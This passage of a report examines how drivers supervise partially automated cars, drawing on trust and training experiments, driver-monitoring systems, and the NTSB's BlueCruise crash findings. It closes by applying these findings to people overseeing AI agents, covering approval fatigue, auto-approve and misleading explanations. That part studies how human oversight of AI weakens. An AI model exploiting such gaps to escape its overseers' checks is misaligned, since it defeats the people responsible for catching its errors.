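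IIHS concludes that partial automation is a convenience feature, with little evidence that it prevents crashes. The data also provide no evidence of net harm, but they would be unlikely to reveal a moderate effect in either direction. Neither analysis could establish whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and most drivers use it only occasionally. Suppose a tenth of all crashes would normally happen on the stretches where owners switch it on. Total crashes would then fall by 5% if the system halved the risk there, or rise by 5% if it raised the risk by half. Better headlights or more careful owners could easily hide either change.

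These cars were also five to 11 years old when IIHS reported the results, and newer systems may be safer or may encourage people to rely on them more. A more recent HLDI analysis covers Mazdas from 2015 to 2023, but it does not isolate partial automation. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that the analysis found fewer claims for cars with features such as emergency braking and lane-departure prevention, and larger benefits for cars with several of these features. Such features act when danger arises and otherwise leave the driving to the driver, so their benefits can't be attributed to partial automation, which the driver has to supervise.

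## Instruction and displays that tell drivers what the system can do

Drivers who know where a car is likely to fail can watch it more closely there. Carmakers and dealers can teach this before the first drive, or a display can keep drivers informed on the road. Discouragingly, some of the test-track drivers who steered into an obstacle they were looking at had taken a class on the car's limits a week earlier, though that class was only one kind of teaching.

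### A five-minute briefing

In an experiment published in 2026, researchers at the Japan Automobile Research Institute gave 55 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system one of three briefings, each lasting about five minutes. After a short practice drive, the drivers supervised a simulated Level 2 car for 15 minutes on a motorway at about 80 km/h.

The minimal briefing said only that the car would steer and control its speed, and that the driver must watch the road and take over if an alert sounded. The capability-focused briefing explained how cameras detect other vehicles and why poor images make the system less accurate. The limitation-focused briefing covered the conditions in which the system works and warned that rain or fog could delay its alerts.

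Drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 at four points.

| Briefing (drivers) | At the start | After the briefing | After practice | After the main drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (20) | 58.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| Capability-focused (15) | 50.7 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| Limitation-focused (20) | 52.3 | 57.5 | 70.3 | 71.8 |

Trust rose significantly over the session, and the rise did not differ significantly between the groups. Most of the rise came during the short practice drive. On average, trust did not rise further in the next 15 minutes, though the last rating came just after an emergency, which may have lowered it.

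Trust rose 19.5 points among the drivers who heard about the system's limits, twice as much as among those given the minimal briefing. The groups were so small that this difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the warning held trust down.

This result may differ from that of the cruise control experiment, in which an idealised description changed how trust developed, because that description was misleading, whereas all three Japanese briefings were accurate. The two longer briefings also overlapped considerably, as both mentioned bad weather and late alerts, and the researchers did not check what drivers had understood from them. The Japanese experiment therefore tested a change of emphasis and provides little evidence on whether false information affects trust.

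At the end of the drive, the vehicle ahead braked harder than the automation could, and the car issued a takeover request by sound and on screen. The median reaction time was 2.1 seconds after capability-focused teaching, 2.8 seconds after limitation-focused teaching and 2.7 seconds after the minimal briefing. Only the difference between the first two was statistically significant. But capability-focused teaching and the minimal briefing still differed by about 0.6 seconds, or 13 metres of travel at that speed, so the experiment doesn't show that they worked equally well. One driver given the minimal briefing took 22.9 seconds to respond.

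The capability-focused group had also looked at the dashboard display for longer when another car cut in earlier in the drive, but its general scanning of the road and mirrors was no better than the other groups'. Paying more attention to the display might help a driver notice a takeover request, but it would help little if the system failed without warning. The experiment did not include such a failure.

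The researchers had expected teaching that focused on the system's limitations to produce the fastest responses. They suggest that drivers who associate failures with fog and rain may wait for those conditions and relax in clear weather, which this drive had throughout. That explanation is plausible but untested. A list of limits can falsely reassure drivers about any situation not on it.

After the emergency, drivers also estimated how much of the drive they had spent thinking about other things. Drivers whose trust had grown more tended to report more mind-wandering (correlation 0.30, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52). The two measures share about 9% of their variation (0.30 squared).

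The correlation can't establish whether growing trust led drivers to let their minds wander. Drivers whose minds wandered may have missed small flaws in the car's driving and so trusted it more. A relaxed temperament could also explain both the trust and the mind-wandering. The timing of the questions could have contributed to the correlation too, because a driver shaken by the emergency might have rated trust lower and remembered being more attentive.

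### Practice, videos and manuals

Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, gave drivers about an hour of preparation instead of five minutes. They divided 84 people into four equal groups. One group had no preparation, another learned from videos and text, and the other two practised takeovers in virtual reality, one with a game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone then drove a simulated Level 3 car while watching a nature documentary, and the car gave ten seconds' notice when a blocked lane required them to take over.

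| Preparation | Score on knowledge test | Average time to take over, first blocked lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 4.63 s |
| Video and text | 46% | 3.72 s |
| Practice with a game controller | 63% | 2.94 s |
| Practice with a wheel and pedals | 66% | 2.83 s |

Drivers took over significantly faster after either kind of practice than after video, and significantly faster after video than with no preparation. Practice also made takeover times more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.53 seconds after practice with the controller, compared with 2.23 seconds without preparation. This matters for safety because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Only drivers who had practised with a wheel and pedals held their lane more steadily after taking over.

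These advantages disappeared by the second blocked lane, because the other drivers had learned from the first. On a real road, the first emergency matters most, and it may come years after the training. But Ebnali and colleagues tested people after a break of at most 30 minutes, so nobody can tell from this experiment how long the benefit lasts.

After the first part of the test drive, both groups that had practised takeovers trusted the car more than the unprepared group did. The unprepared and video groups then caught up, and by the end trust no longer differed significantly between the groups. The practice had taught people to respond quickly to a warning, which does not mean it would also make them watch the road in a Level 2 car.

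Practice was less effective in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. Twelve read owners' manuals, 12 read a short illustrated guide on a tablet, and 12 practised in a simulator with eight situations the systems handle poorly, including a motorcycle, a stationary vehicle, faded lane markings and a lane closed by cones. Within a week, all 36 drove a real car for 30 to 40 minutes, mostly on motorways.

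All three groups scored much higher on a quiz about the systems after training, and still had most of that gain after the road test. Simulator practice did no better than the guide. On true-or-false questions, the simulator group improved less than the manual group immediately after training. On multiple-choice questions, the guide produced the largest immediate gain, but its advantage over the manual was no longer significant after the road test.

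The two experiments on practice measured different things. Ebnali and colleagues had people practise takeovers and then timed their takeovers. Zhang and colleagues had people practise in a simulator and then gave them a written quiz, which people can prepare for well by reading.

On the road, drivers who had read the guide switched on lane keeping 1.40 times as often as those who had read manuals, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. Switching a system on more often isn't clearly safer, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as safer engagement. Drivers might do it because they sensibly turn the system off before each difficult stretch and back on afterwards, or because they want to use it everywhere. The experiment didn't measure where drivers looked or how they responded to a failure, and an experimenter sat in the car to help.

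Training that stressed what a system does well made drivers overconfident, even though it was accurate, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary of Singer and colleagues (2024). The Japanese capability-focused briefing had no such effect on trust, perhaps because it explained how the cameras worked and when they worked poorly.

Many owners get hardly any teaching. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 1,487 American owners of recent cars whether their car had two features that came as standard on it. About 17% wrongly said it had no adaptive cruise control, and 29% wrongly said it had no lane keeping. Owners who were both correct and confident more often cited having used the feature, clear feedback from the car or an explanation from the dealer. These are people's own accounts of how they knew, so they don't prove that a dealer's explanation would help other owners.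 Dealers also have little time to explain features. According to a 2015 J.D. Power report that Zhang and colleagues cite, handing over a new car takes about half an hour, half the length of the virtual-reality training.

### Displays that show how confident the system is

Drivers can be taught before their first drive that snow is a problem, but not whether the snow on a particular road will be bad enough to matter. A display can change as conditions do. Three simulator experiments tested displays that show the automation's level of confidence. Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested one with 59 Swedish drivers in simulated snow. Beller and colleagues (2013) and Kunze and colleagues (2019) tested theirs on drivers who were also busy with other tasks.

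| Experiment | What the driver saw | Trust ratings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helldin and colleagues | A continuous indication of how well the car could drive itself in the snow | Lower than without the display | Took control sooner when needed, but looked away from the road more |
| Beller and colleagues | A symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain | Higher than without the symbol | Longer time to collision when the automation failed |
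| Kunze and colleagues | A stylised heartbeat and a number, which changed with the level of uncertainty | Better matched to the system's uncertainty | Adjusted their gaze to the uncertainty and took over more safely, but did less well on the other task |

All three displays helped drivers respond better when they had to step in, but they affected trust differently. Drivers in the snow trusted the car less when they could see its uncertainty, while Beller's drivers trusted it more. These results needn't conflict, because a single trust rating combines trust in the car's driving with trust in its warnings, as it does after a takeover request.

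Drivers in the snow could look away from the road because the display signalled when to look back. That is reasonable in a Level 3 car. The gaze result is less reassuring for a Level 2 car, where drivers would be monitoring a gauge instead of the road and would be safe only if the gauge dropped before every failure. Drivers in Kunze's study also found their display more demanding, which is a drawback for someone who is allowed to work or read.

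A confidence display depends on the automation detecting when it is likely to be wrong. If the software misclassifies a pale lorry as open sky, the display may show high confidence until the crash.

### Displays that show what the car has detected

One way round this problem is to show drivers what the car has detected so that they can spot its mistakes. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Awareness to Intent*, using a simulated Level 2 car. Each of the 48 drivers experienced six failures without warning, in situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle.

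A quarter of the drivers had no extra display. Another quarter saw coloured boxes over the road scene that marked each pedestrian, vehicle and traffic sign the car had detected. A third group saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping distance. The rest saw both the boxes and the line. When the system failed, the pedestrian might have no box, or the green line might run straight through them.

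Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers without a display (the average rating was 5.2). Showing the planned path had no measurable effect on awareness but raised trust by 15.5 points (the average trust score was about 46). Drivers who saw both scored 20.8 points higher on trust than those with no display, but their awareness was significantly lower than that of drivers who saw only the boxes.

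This combination is worrying because the car had missed the hazard in every event the drivers were rating. Some drivers may have been crediting the display, which had let them see the mistake. But a carmaker that judged the designs by trust scores would choose the one that showed everything, even though drivers who used it were no better informed than those with no display.

Drivers took over in time in about 85% of the events, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. Wang and colleagues propose an indirect effect, in which the display raises drivers' awareness, which leads to successful takeovers. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, so those who had just avoided a pedestrian may have concluded that they had been aware. The experiment could also have missed a useful direct effect, because it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized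 one.

The test was also favourable in one respect, because the drivers had practised on an unannounced failure and then met six more, which gave them good reason to look for missing boxes. An owner who had seen thousands of correct boxes would have less reason to look, but would still have to notice when one was missing.

Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which drivers who could see the car's planned path on the windscreen took over better when the automation failed without warning. Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, reports simulator experiments in which information about the automation increased drivers' trust and acceptance, especially when sounds conveyed the car's manoeuvres. Higher ratings of trust and acceptance don't show that drivers would supervise the system better.

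### Messages that drivers wait for

Giving drivers more information can also make them act later. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019), 30 people searched for letters on a touchscreen while a simulated car drove at 70 mph. Now and then a stopped vehicle appeared ahead, and if it was in their lane, they had to take control and steer round it.

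Each person completed one drive without messages. In another, a voice said "Stopped vehicle ahead". In a third, the voice added either "No action needed" or "Take control now".

| Measure | No message | Vehicle announced | Vehicle announced, then an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time watching the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Time from the vehicle's appearance to taking control | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |
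| Distance from the vehicle when changing lane | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |

Both kinds of message raised trust and reduced the time drivers spent watching the road, by about the same amount. Their effects differed only in how long drivers waited before taking over, which was 9.9 seconds with the instruction and 8.0 seconds when the voice only announced the vehicle. The 9.9 seconds did not differ significantly from the 9.1 seconds with no message, so the experiment doesn't show that informed drivers respond later than uninformed ones.

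The timing of the messages explains much of the difference. "Take control now" came about nine seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared, and drivers took control about a second later, so they seem to have waited for the order. The simple announcement also came at about nine seconds, so drivers in that condition typically acted before they heard it.

Waiting also made sense in this experiment because participants competed for cash, earning points for each letter they found and losing points if they got within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lane. Petersen and colleagues wanted to help people concentrate on the touchscreen, and the full message did this for those who trusted the car. But they didn't test what happens when drivers have learned to wait for an instruction and none comes.

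*With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) found a more favourable result in complex urban environments. When the car shared its awareness of the situation, drivers switched the automation off on their own initiative less often and took no longer to respond in takeovers. This is compatible with the 9.9 seconds, because researchers usually time a takeover response from the request, and by that measure Petersen's drivers were also quick, acting within about a second of the order.

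Whether it is good for drivers to initiate fewer takeovers depends on which takeovers they stop making. A driver loses nothing by no longer grabbing the wheel each time the car approaches a cyclist it has already detected. But when the system fails without warning, only a takeover it did not request can prevent the crash. A display that makes drivers less inclined to intervene could reduce both kinds of takeover, and researchers could not tell them apart from a total count.

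## Alerts, gaze monitoring and lockouts

Showing drivers what the car has detected can't make them look up from a phone, so carmakers use driver-monitoring systems. These systems use sensors in the cabin to infer whether drivers are attentive, and alert them when they seem not to be. In a month-long trial on public roads, drivers responded to the alerts within seconds, but they also learned how little they had to do to stop the alerts.

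### How a driver-monitoring system works

No sensor on the market can detect what a driver is thinking, so designers measure a proxy for attention, usually turning force on the steering wheel, the touch of a hand on it, or the direction of the driver's head and eyes. When that signal disappears, a timer starts. If the timer reaches a set limit, the car issues an alert, followed by stronger ones if the driver still doesn't respond. The right response stops the alerts and resets the timer.

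The table compares two such systems: the version of Tesla's Autopilot that Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied in *Finding windows of opportunity*, and Ford's hands-free BlueCruise, which the NTSB examined after two fatal crashes in 2024.

| | Tesla Autopilot | Ford BlueCruise, hands-free |
|---|---|---|
| What it senses | Turning force on the wheel | Direction of the head and eyes |
| What triggers an alert | Too little turning force, for a time that varies with conditions | Five seconds of continuous looking away from the road ahead |
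| First alert | Icon, written message and flashing blue light | Message on the instrument display, usually with a chime |
| Later alerts | Red icon with beeps, then a continuous tone | Continuous sound, plus an alert the driver can feel |
| Last resort | The car slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive | The car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop |
| What resets it | A nudge of the wheel, or use of a dial or stalk | A look at the road, which can be as short as 0.2 seconds |

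Designers start with a mild alert because a sudden loud one could annoy drivers or startle them into swerving. But a driver reading a phone can't see a dashboard light, so later stages add sound. Mueller and colleagues cite experiments in which Politis and colleagues (2013) found that people are more likely to respond when an alert reaches several senses at once.

### Steering force and gaze

A sensor that measures turning force may miss a hand resting on the wheel, because the hand doesn't turn it enough, and can mistake a knee for a hand. In the Tesla trial, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel just before 52% of the alerts that went no further than the first stage. They also used a knee or another part of the body to stop 126 alerts.

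During the trip that ended in an earlier Tesla crash, in Williston, Florida, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the sensor registered the driver's steering force for a total of 25 seconds. These data don't establish whether the driver had both hands off the wheel for the rest of that time or held it lightly for some of it.

A camera gives more direct evidence of where the driver is looking. Ford's camera sits on the steering column. Its software sorts the driver's gaze into zones such as the central screen, the side windows and the footwells, and classes the driver as attentive only when they are looking through the windscreen.

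Cameras can also fail to monitor a driver, for example when the driver wears very dark sunglasses or a hat. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of the scoring rules of a European car-safety rating programme, allows for such failures if the car alerts the driver within ten seconds that monitoring has stopped working. A camera also can't detect whether a driver will act on what is in front of the car, as the test-track crashes showed.

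### A month with Tesla's reminders

Of the 14 newcomers to partial automation in the Tesla trial, 12 were men, and the average age was 39. Each had about 90 minutes of training and then used a 2020 Model 3 as their own car for a month. The car had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention.

Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. Of these, 98% were initial reminders that went no further, and they lasted three seconds on average. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

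| Week | Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% (95% confidence interval 15% to 38%) and the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64% (23% to 83%). About one alert in 22 escalated in the first week, compared with one in 124 in the fourth.

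Analysts also coded video of each alert and of the ten seconds before and after it. Around initial reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The share of time spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by 9 points, and so did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. After an alert ended, drivers who let go of the wheel did so about a second sooner than in the first week.

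The 26% rise probably understates how much the drivers' behaviour changed. In the first week, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts, so most alerts went to people who were roughly following the instructions. By the fourth week, that share had fallen to 43%. Applied to the rates in the table, these percentages imply that alerts to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose from about 52 per 1,000 miles to about 189. This is a rough estimate because the video was unusable for many alerts.

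Mueller and colleagues analysed only the periods around alerts, so the trial can't show whether drivers were disengaged for more of the month as a whole. A few drivers also supplied a large share of the data. Drivers averaged 276 alerts each, with a standard deviation of 381. Tesla's software changed during the trial, and the researchers did not examine whether the updates affected behaviour.

### Why the reminders did not restore attention

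Autopilot's reminders prompted the drivers to turn the wheel slightly, and they learned to do so. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that if a system trains people to think that nudging the wheel is paying attention, "that's exactly what they'll do."

Drivers' behaviour around each reminder supports this. They looked at the road and mirrors no more after an initial reminder (74% of the time) than before it (77%). During the reminder the figure was 56%, because the reminder appeared on the central screen and drew their eyes away from the road. The share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving fell only from 26% before the reminder to 23% after it.

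Drivers also had good reason to respond before the alerts escalated. In an earlier survey, regular users found attention reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked lockouts. A driver who knows roughly how long the mild stage lasts can finish reading a message and nudge the wheel before it ends. According to Mueller and colleagues, Atwood and colleagues (2019) had found that people get a sense of this timing after fairly brief exposure.

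Escalations may have fallen partly because new users learned that they had to turn the wheel as well as hold it. That would reduce escalated alerts without any change in attentiveness. Hand position was visible on video for nine of the 16 lockouts, and in eight of those the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the first alert began.

The alerts may still have made driving safer by shortening long lapses. An escalated alert lasted 18 seconds on average, and the risk of a crash grows with the length of a lapse. But IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them help little. The trial did not measure safety in a way that could show which effect was larger.

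### Whether lockouts deter drivers

One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, another had two, and two more had one each. Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing the car and locking the driver out are effective deterrents, because lockouts became rarer each week and the driver with 12 lockouts learned to respond faster.

A lockout works for the rest of that drive because it forces the driver to steer. The evidence that it changes later behaviour is much weaker. Every car in the trial had the lockout, so there was no comparison group, and escalated alerts that did not end in a lockout also became rarer. Most of the evidence comes from one driver, who had 11 more lockouts after the first.

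Some drivers may not have understood the penalty. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on during a drive in which it had locked them out, in some cases within two seconds. A better test would assign drivers at random to cars with and without lockouts and compare how long they look away from the road over whole trips.

### The San Antonio crash

Drivers can look away from the road for most of a trip without triggering Ford's alerts, even though a camera that tracks gaze should be harder to satisfy than a steering sensor. A driver who repeatedly looks away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2 never reaches the five-second limit but spends 96% of the time looking away. A driver in San Antonio, Texas, did something similar just before a fatal crash.

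On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph with its hands-free BlueCruise system on when it hit a Honda that was stationary in the middle lane of a motorway. The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station.

The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. The Ford issued alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds. At the second alert, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead, which left enough room to stop.

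In the last five seconds the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Every glance reset the timer, so the car issued no further alert, and the software classified him as attentive.

The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact. The period should be slightly longer than 30 seconds, because the look away that triggered the alert at 29 seconds must have begun at least 34 seconds before impact.

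Glances as short as his are of little use for noticing something unexpected. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022), in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Stationary cars are rare on a clear motorway at night, so a driver doesn't expect one and is likely to miss it if he glances up for only 0.2 seconds.

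### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, another Mach-E with BlueCruise on hit a stationary car in Philadelphia and pushed it into a second one, killing the drivers of those two cars. One of the cars had apparently broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help.

The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. Cannabis may have impaired her further. Her car was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. At that speed, the stopped cars would have been in view for about five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the limit. Another car swerving round them may have hidden them for part of that time.

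The Ford alerted the driver once for looking away, 26 seconds before impact. For the last five seconds, the software recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the road. But an image from the car's camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators tested whether a phone in that position could mislead the software. They seated a driver in a parked Mach-E, matched the posture in the image, and asked him to look at a phone held above the wheel. The software classified him as looking at the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The phone was outside the camera's view, and his eyes were at nearly the same angle as those of someone watching the road.

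The test shows that the driver could have used a phone without triggering an alert, but not that she did. The NTSB describes phone use as likely, but her phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, and the agency never obtained the phone to check for other uses.

### What two crashes can show

The crashes show that BlueCruise's monitoring software could record a driver as attentive who was not supervising the car. One case of each kind is enough to show this, and the parked-car test confirms the weakness involving the phone. The crashes also show that even a timely alert may not be enough. The San Antonio driver received an alert eight seconds before impact but soon looked back at the screen.

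Like other crash investigations, these can't show how common such behaviour is or how soon it develops. People also look at navigation screens and phones in cars they steer themselves.

The NTSB attributes both drivers' inattention partly to over-reliance, which it infers from what they did. In San Antonio, it cites the repeated alerts, the driver's very short glances at the road and his familiarity with BlueCruise. This is reasonable evidence that he was leaving the driving to the car, but nobody measured his trust, and the NTSB could not interview him or obtain the records of a second phone. In Philadelphia, the driver's drinking and speed make over-reliance even harder to establish.

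Drivers would also have struggled to learn about one of the cars' limits. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for cars. The owner's manual warns that the system doesn't prevent crashes, but doesn't specifically mention this limit. Drivers would not discover it by following moving traffic, even over thousands of miles without incident.

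Ford's monitoring was not unusually weak for the American market. IIHS and Consumer Reports had rated BlueCruise favourably against other systems, and the NTSB considers a camera combined with a steering sensor better than a steering sensor alone.

### Systems that add up short glances

A timer that counts only continuous time looking away from the road can't detect a distracted driver who keeps glancing back. The alternative is to add up the time spent looking away over a longer period. Euro NCAP's current rules, version 1.2 from July 2026, give carmakers points for both methods and for detecting phone use.

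| Behaviour | Ford in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP's test |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Detection after 3 to 4 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detection after a total of 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Could pass for looking at the road | Detection required for full phone-use points |

The rules for resetting the count matter as much as the limit. According to the NTSB, Euro NCAP's October 2025 protocol required drivers to look at the road for two seconds to reset it, ten times as long as Ford's 0.2 seconds. The July 2026 version states the principle that drivers must look for long enough to take in the whole situation.

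The San Antonio driver looked away for 80% of the last five seconds before the crash. At that rate, he would have reached a total of ten seconds looking away after 12.5 seconds. It is uncertain whether this would have produced an alert in time, because the car did not record where he was looking between the alert eight seconds before the crash and the start of the detailed data five seconds before it. If he watched the road for two of those three seconds, the count would have restarted and reached only about four seconds by the crash.

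Drivers could also learn to avoid alerts under a stricter rule. With a three-second limit and a two-second reset, a driver could repeatedly look away for 2.9 seconds and back at the road for two, never triggering an alert but spending 59% of the time looking away. This is much safer than 96%, because no lapse is longer than three seconds and each look at the road is long enough to be useful. But the Tesla drivers learned their system's timing within a month, and some drivers would probably learn this one too.

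Stricter systems may also annoy attentive drivers. A long look at a mirror is part of driving, but the mirror may be close to something unrelated to driving. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) warns that systems that can't tell which one the driver is looking at will have to apply the three-second limit to both, and so will issue more alerts to people who are driving properly. The reasoning is sound, though the company sells monitoring systems and so has an interest in making accuracy seem important.

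Euro NCAP's rules reflect this concern. A car earns no points for warning a driver about a long look at a mirror or the instruments, but it can earn points by making its collision and lane-keeping systems more sensitive during that look. If a car both warns drivers and adjusts these systems, the carmaker may let drivers silence distraction warnings for the rest of the journey by acknowledging the first one. This makes the system more tolerable, but it could also remove the warnings for the drivers who most need them. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) adds that a carmaker may lose points if monitoring causes serious problems with driver acceptance on the road.

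These rules specify what a system must detect, and meeting them doesn't show that drivers supervise the car any better. Better reminders alone may not be enough. In the Volvo trial, drivers whose cars had improved attention reminders still spent about a third of their Pilot Assist time on other tasks. Mueller and colleagues suggest that alerts might start sooner and escalate faster for drivers who keep triggering them. This would make the timing harder to exploit, but they have not tested it.

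Another approach is to give the driver more to do. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), whose work the NTSB cites, found that drivers stay more engaged when they can steer along with the automation without switching it off. The car then holds the centre of the lane less precisely, and drivers can feel that it needs their help. This works only in systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise also let drivers make small steering corrections, but hands-free mode didn't require them, and neither driver made any before the crashes.

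### What regulators and Ford have done

In its March 2026 report, the NTSB asked Ford to make its new cars warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and time alerts so that drivers look away as little as possible. It asked NHTSA to require the same of all new Level 2 cars. The NTSB can't require Ford or NHTSA to act on its recommendations.

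Ford made no specific commitment in its first response. It said it was taking the recommendations "under serious consideration" and pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers, Shepardson reported for Reuters on the day the NTSB presented its findings. NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and had three investigations of BlueCruise under way. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise.

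The NTSB first asked for American driver-monitoring standards in 2020. In July 2025, NHTSA told NTSB investigators that SAE International had shown little interest in helping to write them, but that the agency had enough expertise to do so alone. NHTSA presented early results from its research that November.

The European Union has moved faster, requiring gaze-based distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether the driver or the automation is steering. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, sets international rules for approving Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems.

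A second series of amendments to that regulation went forward for a vote in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the draft strengthens the monitoring of disengaged drivers and requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events. It also allows more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres the car starts by itself. Norway's representative welcomed the monitoring but feared the other changes would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

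China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them, and Norway's asked a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses for the technology and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. The chair of the UN working party said it would welcome safety data from any country.

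## What the driving evidence predicts for people who supervise AI

A person who approves an AI agent's actions has roughly the job of a Level 2 driver, because the machine does the work and the person is supposed to catch its mistakes. If the jobs are similar enough, the driving experiments predict how people will supervise AI. But a driver has seconds to react to a visible hazard, whereas someone reading an AI assistant's answer usually has plenty of time but may not be able to see the mistake.

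### Arguments for and against the comparison

Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving division, had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for three years when the car hit a wall as Krikorian tried to take over. In an essay quoted in *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), Krikorian argues that the danger lies in a machine that works almost perfectly, because one that keeps failing keeps people alert and a perfect one needs no supervision. A column in The Irish Times, *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024), raised a similar concern about automated "co-pilots" for coders and doctors.

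Davies (2026), in *the most important number*, applies the driving evidence to managers who check AI-written text. Checking a document is much faster than writing it, but checking exhausts attention. Davies therefore asks how many words a day a manager can check without their mind wandering. Davies thinks companies will probably overestimate that number, because a manager who checks badly may not find out for a long time.

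Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users have to pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can review them. The agent also asks for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. Like Bainbridge, they argue that supervising automation erodes the skills a supervisor needs.

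Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan is under way. The distinction is fair, but it groups AI assistants with search engines. Adaptation can also make supervision worse. Tesla drivers adapted to attention reminders by learning to nudge the wheel.

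Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that users rarely study explanations closely and that the explanations can be wrong. The driving evidence supports their caution, since showing drivers the car's planned path raised their trust without measurably improving their awareness.

The stakes may differ too. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings draws lessons for AI from self-driving cars, but notes that a car can kill someone, whereas a language model may produce nonsense. That justifies worrying less about a chatbot's restaurant recommendations, but not about an agent with access to a company's payments.

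The levels of driving automation apply only partly to AI agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt them to agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines levels by the user's role and treats autonomy as a design decision that need not depend on the agent's capabilities. The same agent can ask the user about every step or about none. A user who turns on auto-approve stops supervising individual actions, even though the agent has not become more reliable.

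### Six differences

| Feature | Level 2 car | AI assistant's answers | AI agent's actions | Over-trust with AI, compared with driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of errors | Usually visible to a driver who looks | A wrong answer can look right | A crashed program is obvious, a subtle bug is not | Worse |
| Feedback | Within seconds | Late or never | Quick if a test fails, otherwise late or never | Worse |
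| Time to respond | Seconds | Usually as long as the reader wants | As long as the agent waits, or none on auto-approve | Less dangerous, except on auto-approve |
| Cost of one check | A glance, repeated all trip | Seconds to hours | Seconds for a simple command, much longer for a large change | Worse |
| Undoing harm | Impossible for deaths and many injuries | Often possible before anyone uses the answer | Possible for saved files, often not for sent messages | Less dangerous for answers, mixed for actions |
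| Changes to the system | Occasional software updates | The provider can change the model remotely | The model, tools and permissions can all change | Uncertain |

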